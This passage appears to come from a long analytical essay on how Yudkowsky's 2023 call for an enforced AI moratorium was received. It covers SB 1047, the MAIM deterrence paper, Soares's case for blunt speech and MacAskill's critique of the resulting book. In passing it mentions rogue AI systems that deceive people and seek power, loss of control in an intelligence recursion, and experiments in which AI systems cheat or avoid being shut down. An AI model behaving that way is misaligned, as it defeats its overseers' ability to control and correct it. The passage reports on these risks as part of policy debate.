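Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, discussed the essay's prediction but not its policy proposals. His article *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which Skeptic published online in July 2024, quoted three passages about everyone dying and did not mention air strikes or nuclear war. ("Protopia" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a world that gets slightly better each year.) Shermer applied the label "AI Dystopian" to both Yudkowsky and the signatories of the six-month letter.

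Several of Shermer's seven reasons for doubt assume that an AI would lack the emotions and drives that evolution gave humans. Without feelings, he argued, it could not want anything. But he had himself explained that Yudkowsky feared indifference rather than malice, and a chess program beats people without feeling anything. A better objection is his claim that progress will be gradual enough for people to see trouble coming and correct it, because it challenges Yudkowsky's view that people would get no chance to learn from the first serious failure.

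Shermer also warned that a halt would cause deaths by delaying new drugs. He did not mention the exception for biology that Yudkowsky had considered.

Shermer recommended a paper by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety as an alternative to "apocalyptic rhetoric". The paper sorts the dangers into malicious use, races between states or companies, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that deceive people and seek power. The last of these is close to what Yudkowsky feared, and the Center had published the extinction statement a year earlier. Shermer was willing to recommend a discussion of rogue AI when it was calm and appeared beside three more familiar dangers. He is one example of the kind of reader that critics of the essay had worried about losing.

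### The fight over California's bill

Calm wording helped the Center much less once it supported a law. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to follow safety protocols and made them liable for certain harms. Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Andreessen's firm and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed it. Its reporter noted that the Center received money from Open Philanthropy, which had ties to effective altruism (EA). Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things."

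Other opponents attacked the belief in extinction. Reason made the accusation in its headline, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Another writer complained that billionaires who believed in "human extinction" were paying the salaries of people at the Center, a co-sponsor of the bill, and joked that amendments had reduced the bill from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. The joke was about damage to the industry and did not refer to Yudkowsky's proposal.

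The bill's text also drew complaints. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that the bill would cripple academic research, and Representative Zoe Lofgren thought it had little evidence behind it and used arbitrary thresholds. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed false claims about how confident developers would have to be in their models' safety, the meaning of perjury, the "kill switch" requirement, and who the law would cover. None of these claims concerned air strikes, though a list of errors about a bill would not normally include a magazine essay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

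The critics quoted here attacked the sponsors of SB 1047 for their funding, their links to effective altruism and their belief that AI could cause human extinction. They could have made the same attacks if Yudkowsky had never written the essay, though somebody may well have used its strike sentence against the bill on social media. Blaming the essay for the hostility also doesn't explain why people who gave a very mild warning received so much of it.

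### MIRI turns to the public

Meanwhile, MIRI was moving further towards public warning. Bourgon and Yudkowsky gave the release of ChatGPT and the Bankless interview as reasons, but both came before the essay, so they cannot show whether MIRI's leaders thought the essay had helped.

TIME reported that Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful in 2023 because worry about AI was becoming mainstream. A MIRI spokesperson also told the magazine that the organisation did not match employees' retirement savings because it expected AI to disrupt the future too much for traditional retirement planning to make sense. This is some evidence against Andreessen's suggestion that such people are motivated by salary, although the policy also saves MIRI money.

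### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks returned to the subject of extinction with very different co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that supplies AI laboratories with training data. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters", meaning physical attacks, as one way for states to stop each other's AI projects. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, they also summarised the paper in TIME, the magazine that had published Yudkowsky's proposal.

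Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that states have a reason to wreck a rival's project if it comes close to building a superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them all. Once every government understands this, a dash for superintelligence looks pointless. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other. They believed that it already described relations between the AI superpowers.

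They did not expect governments to begin with bombs, and drew up an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spying on a rival developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
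4. Physical attacks on those data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, such as strikes on many data centers at once or threats to targets unconnected with AI.

They thought the fourth step "likely unnecessary" but argued that no state could rule it out by building better defenses. Nobody can currently protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get at it.

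Their precedents are also useful for judging Yudkowsky's proposal. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, shows that a state can sabotage a dangerous programme without dropping bombs, although Iran, like Iraq and Syria, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. That case is closer to the one Yudkowsky had in mind, because it involved a great power developing something its rivals feared.

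### How close it was to the essay

Much of the paper would have been familiar to Yudkowsky's readers. The three authors worried most about what they called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research without people. Their example was 10,000 copies of one artificial researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a human. They wrote that if people started this at full speed with existing safeguards, losing control was "highly likely and the default", and there might be only one chance to get it right. They also thought states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force, and that each side's readiness to attack had to be common knowledge. Yudkowsky had argued for announced red lines on the same grounds.

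But they rejected a voluntary moratorium. Armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger a halt, hacking and autonomous operation. Nobody had a reliable way to verify compliance, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their objection about enforcement does not apply to Yudkowsky, who had proposed to enforce his moratorium, but their objection about verification does, because he had not said who would inspect.

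The two plans also use force for different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted an alliance to enforce a ban on outsiders, whereas under MAIM each rival threatens the others and is vulnerable in turn. "Superintelligence Strategy" offered an answer to the Russian reader who had asked in 2023 whether Americans would accept the bombing of an American data center, since it expected China to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence. MAIM also needs no treaty, only rivals who understand their situation. That avoids Kalish's question about what gives an alliance authority over countries that never joined it, but it lets each state judge for itself when its survival is at stake.

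The threat also depends less on p(doom) because states fear a rival's success. In 2023 titotal had objected that a government which did not believe in the extinction risk would see only a foreign power attacking its industry. Under MAIM, a leader who thinks superintelligence will be perfectly obedient has an especially strong reason to stop an enemy from getting it. But states would then also have reasons to attack safe projects.

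The lower steps of the escalation ladder make the threat easier to believe, since a government that would never risk nuclear war over a training run might well hack it. "Superintelligence Strategy" pointed out that training runs are unpredictable enough for victims to mistake sabotage for ordinary bugs, which lets the attacker avoid a diplomatic crisis. But MAIM is supposed to work by deterrence, and an attack that nobody notices can only delay a project, not deter the victim from continuing.

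Finally, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended building AI weapons, making chips domestically and using AI throughout the economy, and they did not want to postpone superintelligence forever. States would put large data centers far from cities and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could report whether a site was training a forbidden model without revealing the site's secrets. Ordinary commercial services could then continue. The three men did not intend the standoff to last for decades, whereas Yudkowsky thought safety research might take thirty years or more.

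### The comparison on LessWrong

When LessWrong users discussed the paper, one welcomed its candor about physical attacks on data centers. Another, who worked in Washington policy circles, was puzzled that anyone thought this took candor. He pointed out that American officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with military force. In Washington, he said, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it.

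The first user blamed the reaction to the essay. He said people in AI policy had seen opponents make fun of Yudkowsky and assumed the same would happen to anyone else who mentioned force. Some had told him that Yudkowsky's remark was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and had shown him mocking Twitter threads as proof. He thought they had a point but misunderstood how such reactions work. His account is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the essay made Yudkowsky's own allies more reluctant to discuss enforcement. Critics in 2023 had hardly considered this harm, which the allies partly brought on themselves.

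Another participant observed that Yudkowsky had proposed a preventive strike, not retaliation for a cyberattack. A commenter replied that, at a sufficiently abstract level, his plan was still not very different from the new paper's ladder. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had left out everything that would have shown a neutral official that he understood the size of the task, such as the steps before a strike and how to reach an agreement, track chips and detect cheating. The commenter added that officials had little time to assess an argument from first principles and needed concrete evidence or expert opinion. In Yudkowsky's place, the commenter would have concentrated on testing models for dangerous behavior, to convince technical experts first and then use their agreement to change policy.

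The advice is sensible, but Yudkowsky was writing a short magazine piece for the public, and he doubted that tests would give a warning in time. The commenter also disagreed with his confidence, saying that the right strategy looks very different to someone who puts the risk at 20 or even 50 percent. Some of the apparent advice about presentation is therefore disagreement about the danger.

### Wording, author or timing?

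Policy circles received the paper more respectfully. Hendrycks discussed it for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restated the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviewed the grounds for it, examining the prediction of strikes on computing and energy infrastructure like any other. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were answering published critiques in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

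The wording may explain part of the difference. Yudkowsky told governments what they should be willing to do, while Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly described what states would do anyway. The LessWrong user who praised their candor disliked how they kept presenting things they wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Describing air strikes as a prediction made them easier to discuss, because someone who predicts an attack does not have to defend it. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who proposed a policy backed by force should admit the harm involved, and he was criticized for doing so.

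Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is also harder to dismiss as a prophet of doom than a self-taught researcher is. Yet Hendrycks had been a target in the SB 1047 fight less than a year earlier. His views on extinction had not become respectable since then, but he was now writing with Schmidt and Wang, and about China rather than about regulating Californian companies. This suggests that allies and subject matter count for more than any one author's reputation.

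Timing also helped, though nobody can say how much. The LessWrong commenter who criticised Yudkowsky's presentation thought that many more people in policy now put the risk above 10 percent, partly because of the widespread discussion of AI in 2023. If so, the essay may have helped create the audience that received the later paper politely. But the commenter credited Yudkowsky's earlier, more abstract arguments, and much else happened in those two years.

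A simpler explanation is that the second proposal was less demanding. An American official could accept all of *Superintelligence Strategy* and still support a growing AI industry, while accepting the essay meant shutting that industry down. The paper's politer reception is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky could have won the same hearing for a ban by writing more carefully.

Some people who feared extinction disliked the new approach for that reason. In the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to… Doom?*, one critic argued that if the risk of losing control had really reached double digits, prominent figures should campaign for a peaceful diplomatic solution, even if a moratorium seemed impossible to enforce.

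The commenter who had criticised Yudkowsky's presentation no longer thought that people worried about AI had to agree. In 2023 he and others had feared that the essay would look bad for "safety as a whole". By 2025 so many different people were worried about AI that Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and the protest group Pause AI could each make their own case and disown the others. He thought effective altruists had been wrong to treat their reputation as shared and expect a veto over what others said. He called the essay a "hail mary", a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game, and was glad enough that Yudkowsky had published it.

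## 2025: Soares and Yudkowsky repeat the demand in a book

In the summer of 2023, a few months after the essay appeared, Nate Soares began meeting political staffers. They were receptive enough that he started telling Yudkowsky the world was ready for a book. The two began work early in 2024, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025.

MIRI's leaders took their lesson more from private meetings than from the public reaction to the essay. Soares explained this lesson in June 2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he also posted on LessWrong. He did not mention the essay, and neither did anyone in the long LessWrong discussion. The closest anyone came was a commenter who thought that past talk of "certain radical ways to stop AI risks" might be dangerous and put people off. It is hard to tell from this whether Soares counted the essay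 as a success.

### The case for courage

Soares wants people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He thinks listeners learn that extinction is a shameful subject when a speaker brings it up apologetically, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also advises pointing out that Nobel laureates, heads of laboratories and the most cited researchers share the worry. One commenter warned that this would not be enough, because policymakers constantly hear contradictory claims about AI and will want an explanation.

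Soares uses "courage" to refer to what people say, and he accepts that an arrogant manner can cause a backlash. Speakers pass his test if they name the central problem and convey how bad they think it is. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone fails if they talk to officials only about terrorists making bioweapons. Someone with a lower p(doom) can pass by stating it without embarrassment. A LessWrong user who did not believe the claim in the book's title accepted the advice on those terms.

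This is less than Yudkowsky did in 2023. Soares's test covers the danger, but not how bluntly a speaker should describe enforcement. Many critics of the essay had objected to its bluntness about enforcement.

### Dinners and endorsements

Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe humanity out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

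The guests had clearly misjudged the official. But the official already believed in the danger, so the story does not show that blunt speech persuades anyone. A commenter made a similar point, calling the story evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them. Soares replied that the guests had been surprised, and that they had spoken more plainly at later meetings, which seemed to him to have good effects.

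Officials who agree to dinner with the president of MIRI are probably already interested in AI, since those who find the subject ridiculous can decline. Soares could not share all the details of these dinners, so outsiders can't tell how many went badly. He did report that several members of Congress had praised the book privately but that none would yet endorse it publicly.

Soares was able to say more about the endorsements he and Yudkowsky had collected before publication. Cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Of the roughly seven national security professionals the two men approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. They also contacted people through slight personal connections, including former Federal Reserve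 chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost everyone in that group thought the issue was important, and most gave a solid endorsement.

Five out of seven is a good result for a book with that title, but the sample is small. If only half of all such professionals would have praised the book, a random group of seven would still include five or more who did about 23 percent of the time. Soares did not explain how he and Yudkowsky chose the seven. The LessWrong user who picked the post for the site's curated list suspected that a lot of effort had gone into getting strong quotations rather than representative ones. A ban would also need the support of elected officials, most of whom had declined to comment. The endorsers were reacting to a whole book, which has room to explain why an AI might kill people, while Yudkowsky had skipped most of that explanation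 in TIME.

One of Soares's critics on LessWrong thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that staffers had been receptive in 2023, and that the dinner took place before models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made officials pay more attention. He also credited experiments in which AI systems cheat or avoid being shut down, and people who had spent two years making the case bluntly. But by the summer of 2023 staffers had already seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, so their reaction to Soares doesn't show how much his frankness mattered.

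Another commenter had worked on a report, written mostly in 2023, and met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction" or even "AGI". The commenter wrote that in 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously, and that the biggest single cause was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A friend of Soares's also cautioned him that courage working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. The same objection applies to using the book's reception to defend the essay.

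### What hedging costs

Soares also argues that hedging itself does harm. His example is SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Some of its drafters are his friends, and he had advised them to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to regulate accordingly. One of them took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion because Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies. He thought politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction, and that little in it suggested it was. He wrote that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that listeners can often tell when something is "fishy".

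Soares admitted that the veto fitted both interpretations. His critic pointed out that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and asked which opponents would have supported a stronger one. Soares did not name any. He recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have affected his memory. The drafters wanted to pass a law, while he mainly wanted to change what people thought the law was for, so the veto is weak evidence about whether his advice would have achieved his aim.

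A commenter who had spent about a year at the protest group PauseAI said the plan had been to recruit people through more familiar complaints about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. The commenter now thinks extinction should come first in everything PauseAI does. This is only one failed campaign, and nobody knows whether the artists would have responded better to a message about extinction.

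Some people hedge because they are unsure. One commenter, speaking for those who put the risk at about 25 percent, said they could not honestly tell officials that the whole thing should stop, because a badly designed halt might make matters worse. The commenter compared demanding a halt to the position of the Iranian leftists who were certain that the Shah's regime had to end and did not foresee how much could go wrong when it did. Soares thinks such people should begin with the belief they share with the pessimists, that companies are recklessly building something they barely understand. That would make their message clearer without committing them to the worldwide ban that he and Yudkowsky want.

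Some readers wanted to go further than Soares. Geoffrey Miller argued that the public would not believe warnings about extinction from people who were afraid to call AI developers evil. Others then brought in Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and had preordered the book, found the comparison abhorrent and said it did not make him want to talk to the people making it. Soares, who was moderating the discussion, called the question of whether AI workers are evil a "controversy attractor" and encouraged people to avoid it. Barak's reaction resembles that of TeddyW, the AI developer who took offense at the essay in 2023, and people like them accept blunt warnings about the danger more easily than blunt criticism of themselves.

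### The plan in the book

Scott Alexander summarised the book's proposals in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The leading countries would sign a treaty banning further progress in AI. Anyone who gathered a large number of GPUs would have to accept inspections, but private individuals could own a few without a licence, and the book suggests a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research that makes AI cheaper to train. Signatories would stop other countries from building AI, with military strikes if necessary, and would treat threats of nuclear retaliation as blackmail and refuse to give in. The regime would last for decades. Soares and Yudkowsky hint that people might use the time to enhance human intelligence and set smarter researchers to work on AI safety, as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2023.

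The ban on research is new. In the essay, Yudkowsky's only answer to better training methods was to lower the ceiling on computing power over time. In the book, he and Soares also propose stopping those improvements.

On the book's website, in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Soares and Yudkowsky accepted that, since nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, their aim "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". They think this is more practical than it sounds. Only a few companies can make AI chips, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, and one of the key machines is made only by the Dutch company ASML. Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

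Large data centers are also hard to hide. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much power as a small city. A government might bury a data center in a mountain and run it on diesel, but by the website's estimate 10,000 chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

Algorithms are harder to police, because a researcher can improve one without a large supply of electricity. Soares and Yudkowsky estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the necessary skills, though they say a cautious estimate could be much higher. They expect most of these people to obey a law against publishing this research or running experiments for it.

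### A draft treaty

The If Anyone Builds It website also has a model agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are not policymakers and know little international law. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would automatically have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members, with one vote each, would elect the other ten.

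The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² in advance and could do smaller ones freely. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. This chip limit is twice the book's. It fits the limits on training runs, since 16 H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban.

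Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use or rerun a declared computation to check that it was what the operator claimed. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. The agency could also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked and lived. In return, members could keep using AI that is far from superintelligence, and the council could approve exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

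Members could use force as a last resort against anyone building a superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage a project with cyberattacks, or seize or destroy its chips. They would have to limit harm to civilians, say publicly what would make them stop, and take no territory.

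### What changed after the essay

| | The essay (2023) | The book and its website (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | End new large training runs and shut down large GPU clusters; a possible exception for biology | Ban further AI progress, including research on efficiency; monitored chips may run existing AI |
| Chip limits | A falling ceiling on computing power, with no figure; tracking of all GPUs sold | Eight top chips of 2024 without supervision in the book, 16 in the draft treaty |
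| Countries that do not sign | Agreements to stop the work moving there; force if they build a cluster | No AI chips from members; sanctions and diplomacy before force |
| Strikes | Be willing to destroy a rogue data center | The same, as a last resort, against members and non-members |
| Nuclear risk | Accept some risk of a nuclear exchange | Strike even if the target threatens nuclear war; the draft treaty has no article on this |
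| Duration | Indefinite | Decades in the book; unlimited in the draft treaty, with a review every three years |
| Ordinary readers | No request | Talk to people, protest and vote; pledge to join a march |

Soares and Yudkowsky softened the demand to shut down computing clusters. In the essay, Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large ones, but the new plan would let some keep running systems like ChatGPT while inspectors watched. The new plan is stricter about research because it adds a ban on improving algorithms, and enforcing that ban means watching scientists as well as machines.

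They also gave readers something to do, which one LessWrong user had said the essay lacked. Politicians can say they are open to a treaty, and everyone else can take part in ordinary politics. The designer of the website's march page explains in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty, and that the march will go ahead only if 100,000 sign up. The pledge is conditional, like the letter Raemon wanted in 2023, in which laboratories would promise to stop if enough others did.

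The plan for enforcement is much better explained. The list of milder measures supports the defenders who said in 2023 that governments would not begin with bombs. The draft also lets members use force against one another, which answers the Russian reader who had asked whether Americans would accept a strike on an American data center. Devin Kalish had wondered which body would give such an alliance its authority, and the agency is a partial answer. But the draft sets no minimum number of members, and a single government may attack on "credible evidence", with the council reviewing the attack only afterwards. The legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a country that has not signed is unlikely to agree that its training run is one.

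Soares and Yudkowsky take the same position on nuclear weapons as Yudkowsky did in his clarification of 31 March 2023, and state it more bluntly than the sentence in TIME. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that governments should make their readiness to use force very clear, to avoid miscalculation, and that saving humanity would justify even a war if the other country chose to escalate. They expect this to happen rarely, because leaders who understood the danger would want a ban for their own sake. A country might defect if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction, but Soares and Yudkowsky consider those odds badly wrong. But many specialists would put the risk nearer to 5 percent than to 95, and a government may well listen to them.

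Their new precedent is the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Like the Israeli air strikes, it hit a country without nuclear weapons. They also say that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years. Yet a note to the draft treaty lists four countries, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world survived those failures, but Soares and Yudkowsky say it would not survive one superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work better than the model they cite.

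### Why they kept the strikes in

Alexander, whose own p(doom) is below 25 percent, thought the plan made sense given Soares and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he would have said less about strikes. He wrote that their many hostile critics love to exaggerate that part. He would have simply said that the treaty follows the usual arms control playbook. He was more interested in how to get the major countries to agree, which Yudkowsky had not explained in 2023 either.

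Defenders of bluntness draw a different conclusion from the same hostility. If critics will distort anything, an author gains little by being vague and loses the chance to tell readers what a ban requires. SB 1047 gives them some support, because its drafters left out extinction and opponents still called it doomsday-driven. But some distortions are more convincing than others. Marc Andreessen could link his talk of air strikes to a real sentence in TIME, and without one he would have found it harder to persuade a neutral reader. Still, Yudkowsky would probably have seen Alexander's summary as the kind of euphemism he had criticised in 2023, when he cited Orwell. Alexander also wrote that governments must "at least credibly bluff", while Soares and Yudkowsky want them to mean it.

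Alexander had once asked MIRI why he should recommend it for a grant over better-connected groups, and it answered "moral clarity". He observed that MIRI and the moderates both say what they believe, and that each side happens to think its own message is the better publicity. That coincidence is a reason to be careful with either side's anecdotes.

Soares argues that frankness works. Just before the book came out, Yudkowsky made the more modest claim that somebody owes it to the public even if it might not work. When Albergotti (2025) asked him about the alarm in the book's message for the Semafor article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he accepted that it might turn some people off, but thought that sooner or later somebody "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how people react. He had told Dwarkesh Patel something similar in 2023, when he thought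 it would lack dignity not to try.

They would need to know what a bad response looks like to learn from how the world responds. On his podcast in January 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, and sounded rather dismissive. Later, Vice President Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took both exchanges as bad signs, but Soares thought they were good signs because Cruz and Vance were at least discussing the real issue.

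## What the book's critics took from 2023

Scott Alexander, Clara Collier and Kelsey Piper, who all think advanced AI could be catastrophic, each published a long review of the book in 2025 without mentioning the TIME essay. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, did mention it, and suspected that it had turned a wealthy potential donor against the whole field of AI safety. One of Alexander's readers quoted the nuclear-risk sentence approvingly in a comment.

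The other critics mostly repeated complaints from 2023, especially that Yudkowsky was too sure of himself and said too much about force. They were reviewing the book, so their opinions are weak evidence about the essay's effects. Of these critics, only MacAskill claimed to have seen an effect.

### MacAskill's potential donor

MacAskill first reviewed the book on X, in a post that had more than 100,000 views. He had hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares would take account of recent developments in AI and the objections to their older arguments, and he was disappointed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MacAskill told the story about the donor in a comment on that reply.

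In the conversation, which took place the year before, MacAskill urged someone to start funding AI safety. The person already took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and, he said, could have doubled the philanthropic money in the field. He called the conversation "a total misfire". The person thought "AI safety" meant "stop AI development", was sure that would never happen, and was annoyed to be hearing what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill wrote, "My guess was that EY's TIME article was a big factor there."

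In 2023 critics predicted that the essay would drive away allies. It may have driven away a major donor in MacAskill's account, but this is a single anecdote, and the link to the essay is a guess. MacAskill did not name the donor or report that the donor had mentioned the essay. By 2024 anyone could have got the idea that AI safety meant stopping AI from other sources, such as the six-month letter or PauseAI's protests. The donor might also have kept the money anyway. MacAskill was there to explain that people in the field do many other things, and the conversation still failed, which suggests that the wrong definition was not the only obstacle.

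If he guessed right, the essay would have damaged the reputation of the people giving the warning, but not the donor's belief in the danger. That is a smaller harm than the one titotal and others had feared, that the public would dismiss the whole subject. It would also have to be weighed against any donors the essay brought in, whose number MacAskill did not try to estimate. In March 2023 a forum user had hoped that Jeff Bezos's interest in Yudkowsky would lead to more money for alignment research.

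Greg Colbourn, who had defended the strike sentence in 2023, was unimpressed by the donor. He doubted that anyone who thought stopping AI was a dumb idea really took the risk seriously, and he wrote that people have to try for a pause whether or not it is realistic. But according to MacAskill, the donor objected that a halt would never happen, and Yudkowsky also thought it very unlikely when he wrote the essay. A donor who shares that forecast and wants results can reasonably decline to fund the attempt.

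### Many small measures or one large one

MacAskill told the story as part of a wider disagreement about strategy. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, and his own estimate is between 1 and 10 percent. He wants what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many technical and political measures at once that each help a bit. He thinks many of them are easy wins. They include ways to slow an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

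MacAskill, the critic with the most damaging story about the essay, gave three reasons why promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's view might do harm. People might neglect easier wins. They might accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development in so few hands that a group of humans could use it to seize power. And they might give up, reasoning that if only a decades-long ban can save humanity and no such ban is coming, there is no point in working on the problem. MacAskill thought gloomy messages about climate change already had this effect on some people. He added that these risks were no reason for anybody to mislead the public about their views, and he described himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing more good than harm by shouting their message.

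To keep his own bias out of it, he asked the language model GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book and predict what readers would think it was about. It predicted that they would see a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto calling for governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centers. This is plausible, but it doesn't replace asking readers. The wording is also close to the TIME headline, which may well have been in the model's training data.

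MacAskill often changes his mind about whether faster AI development today is good or bad, and at the time he leaned towards thinking it mildly good, so his position is not simply a milder version of MIRI's. He reasons that if an intelligence explosion started earlier, there would be fewer chips, so a shortage of computing power would hold it back more, and society would notice the danger sooner. He expects full automation of AI research to compress three to five years of progress into one, though he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to something much faster. On this reasoning, an immediate ban might make things worse.

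MacAskill's critics did not believe that the small measures would be enough. One LessWrong reader asked how these measures could delay AGI by several decades or make it safe, and why MacAskill's list could not include "propose to the public a plan that would actually work". Colbourn doubted that the easier wins would bring the risk below 50 percent.

The two sides disagree about how well small measures work. Suppose that ten measures each remove 5 percent of the remaining risk, or about 40 percent in total. Someone who starts at 10 percent would end at about 6, and someone who starts at 95 percent would end at about 57. Colbourn would be right that the pessimist's risk stays above half, but it would have fallen by 38 percentage points, compared with 4 for an optimist like MacAskill. If small measures worked like this, pessimists would have the most reason to support them. Yudkowsky's side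 thinks they hardly work at all. Bensinger, paraphrasing a conversation with a MIRI colleague, described the alignment progress that humans and weaker AI systems would make during a race to superintelligence as "basically none".

MacAskill replied that he did not see how anyone could be so confident of this. People might get help from AI systems, and might buy time by restricting them or by making deals with misaligned ones. He asked why all of this should make no meaningful difference even on average, so that only a global moratorium would help. Colbourn asked in return why anyone should be confident that such work is enough. Neither question settles much, because MacAskill can think the work is worth doing without believing it is sufficient.

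### What Bensinger thought MacAskill meant

In his review, MacAskill quoted the book's demand that governments make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. He called the proposal "extremely unlikely to happen" and wrote that it distracted from more concrete technical and political work. He added that it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, since stopping the leading developers gives others time to catch up.

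Bensinger took this as a rejection of almost any limit on the race. In his reply he wrote that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to "sit back and let it happen" and opposed government monitoring of computing power. He listed several things that would all have to go right under MacAskill's approach, including that alignment is fairly easy and that even the least careful companies behave responsibly, and he thought it hard to be more than 90 percent sure of them all. He wrote that you would not put your family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that if it were the only way out of a war zone, you would at least be loud about how desperate things were.

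He also answered MacAskill's complaints. He argued that calling a proposal unlikely can make it unlikely, because many ideas look politically hopeless until they suddenly look possible. He doubted that campaigning for chip monitoring got in the way of other safety work, unless that work involved building superintelligent machines. He added that people who would want governments to step in only under certain conditions could say so loudly and let others judge whether those conditions hold.

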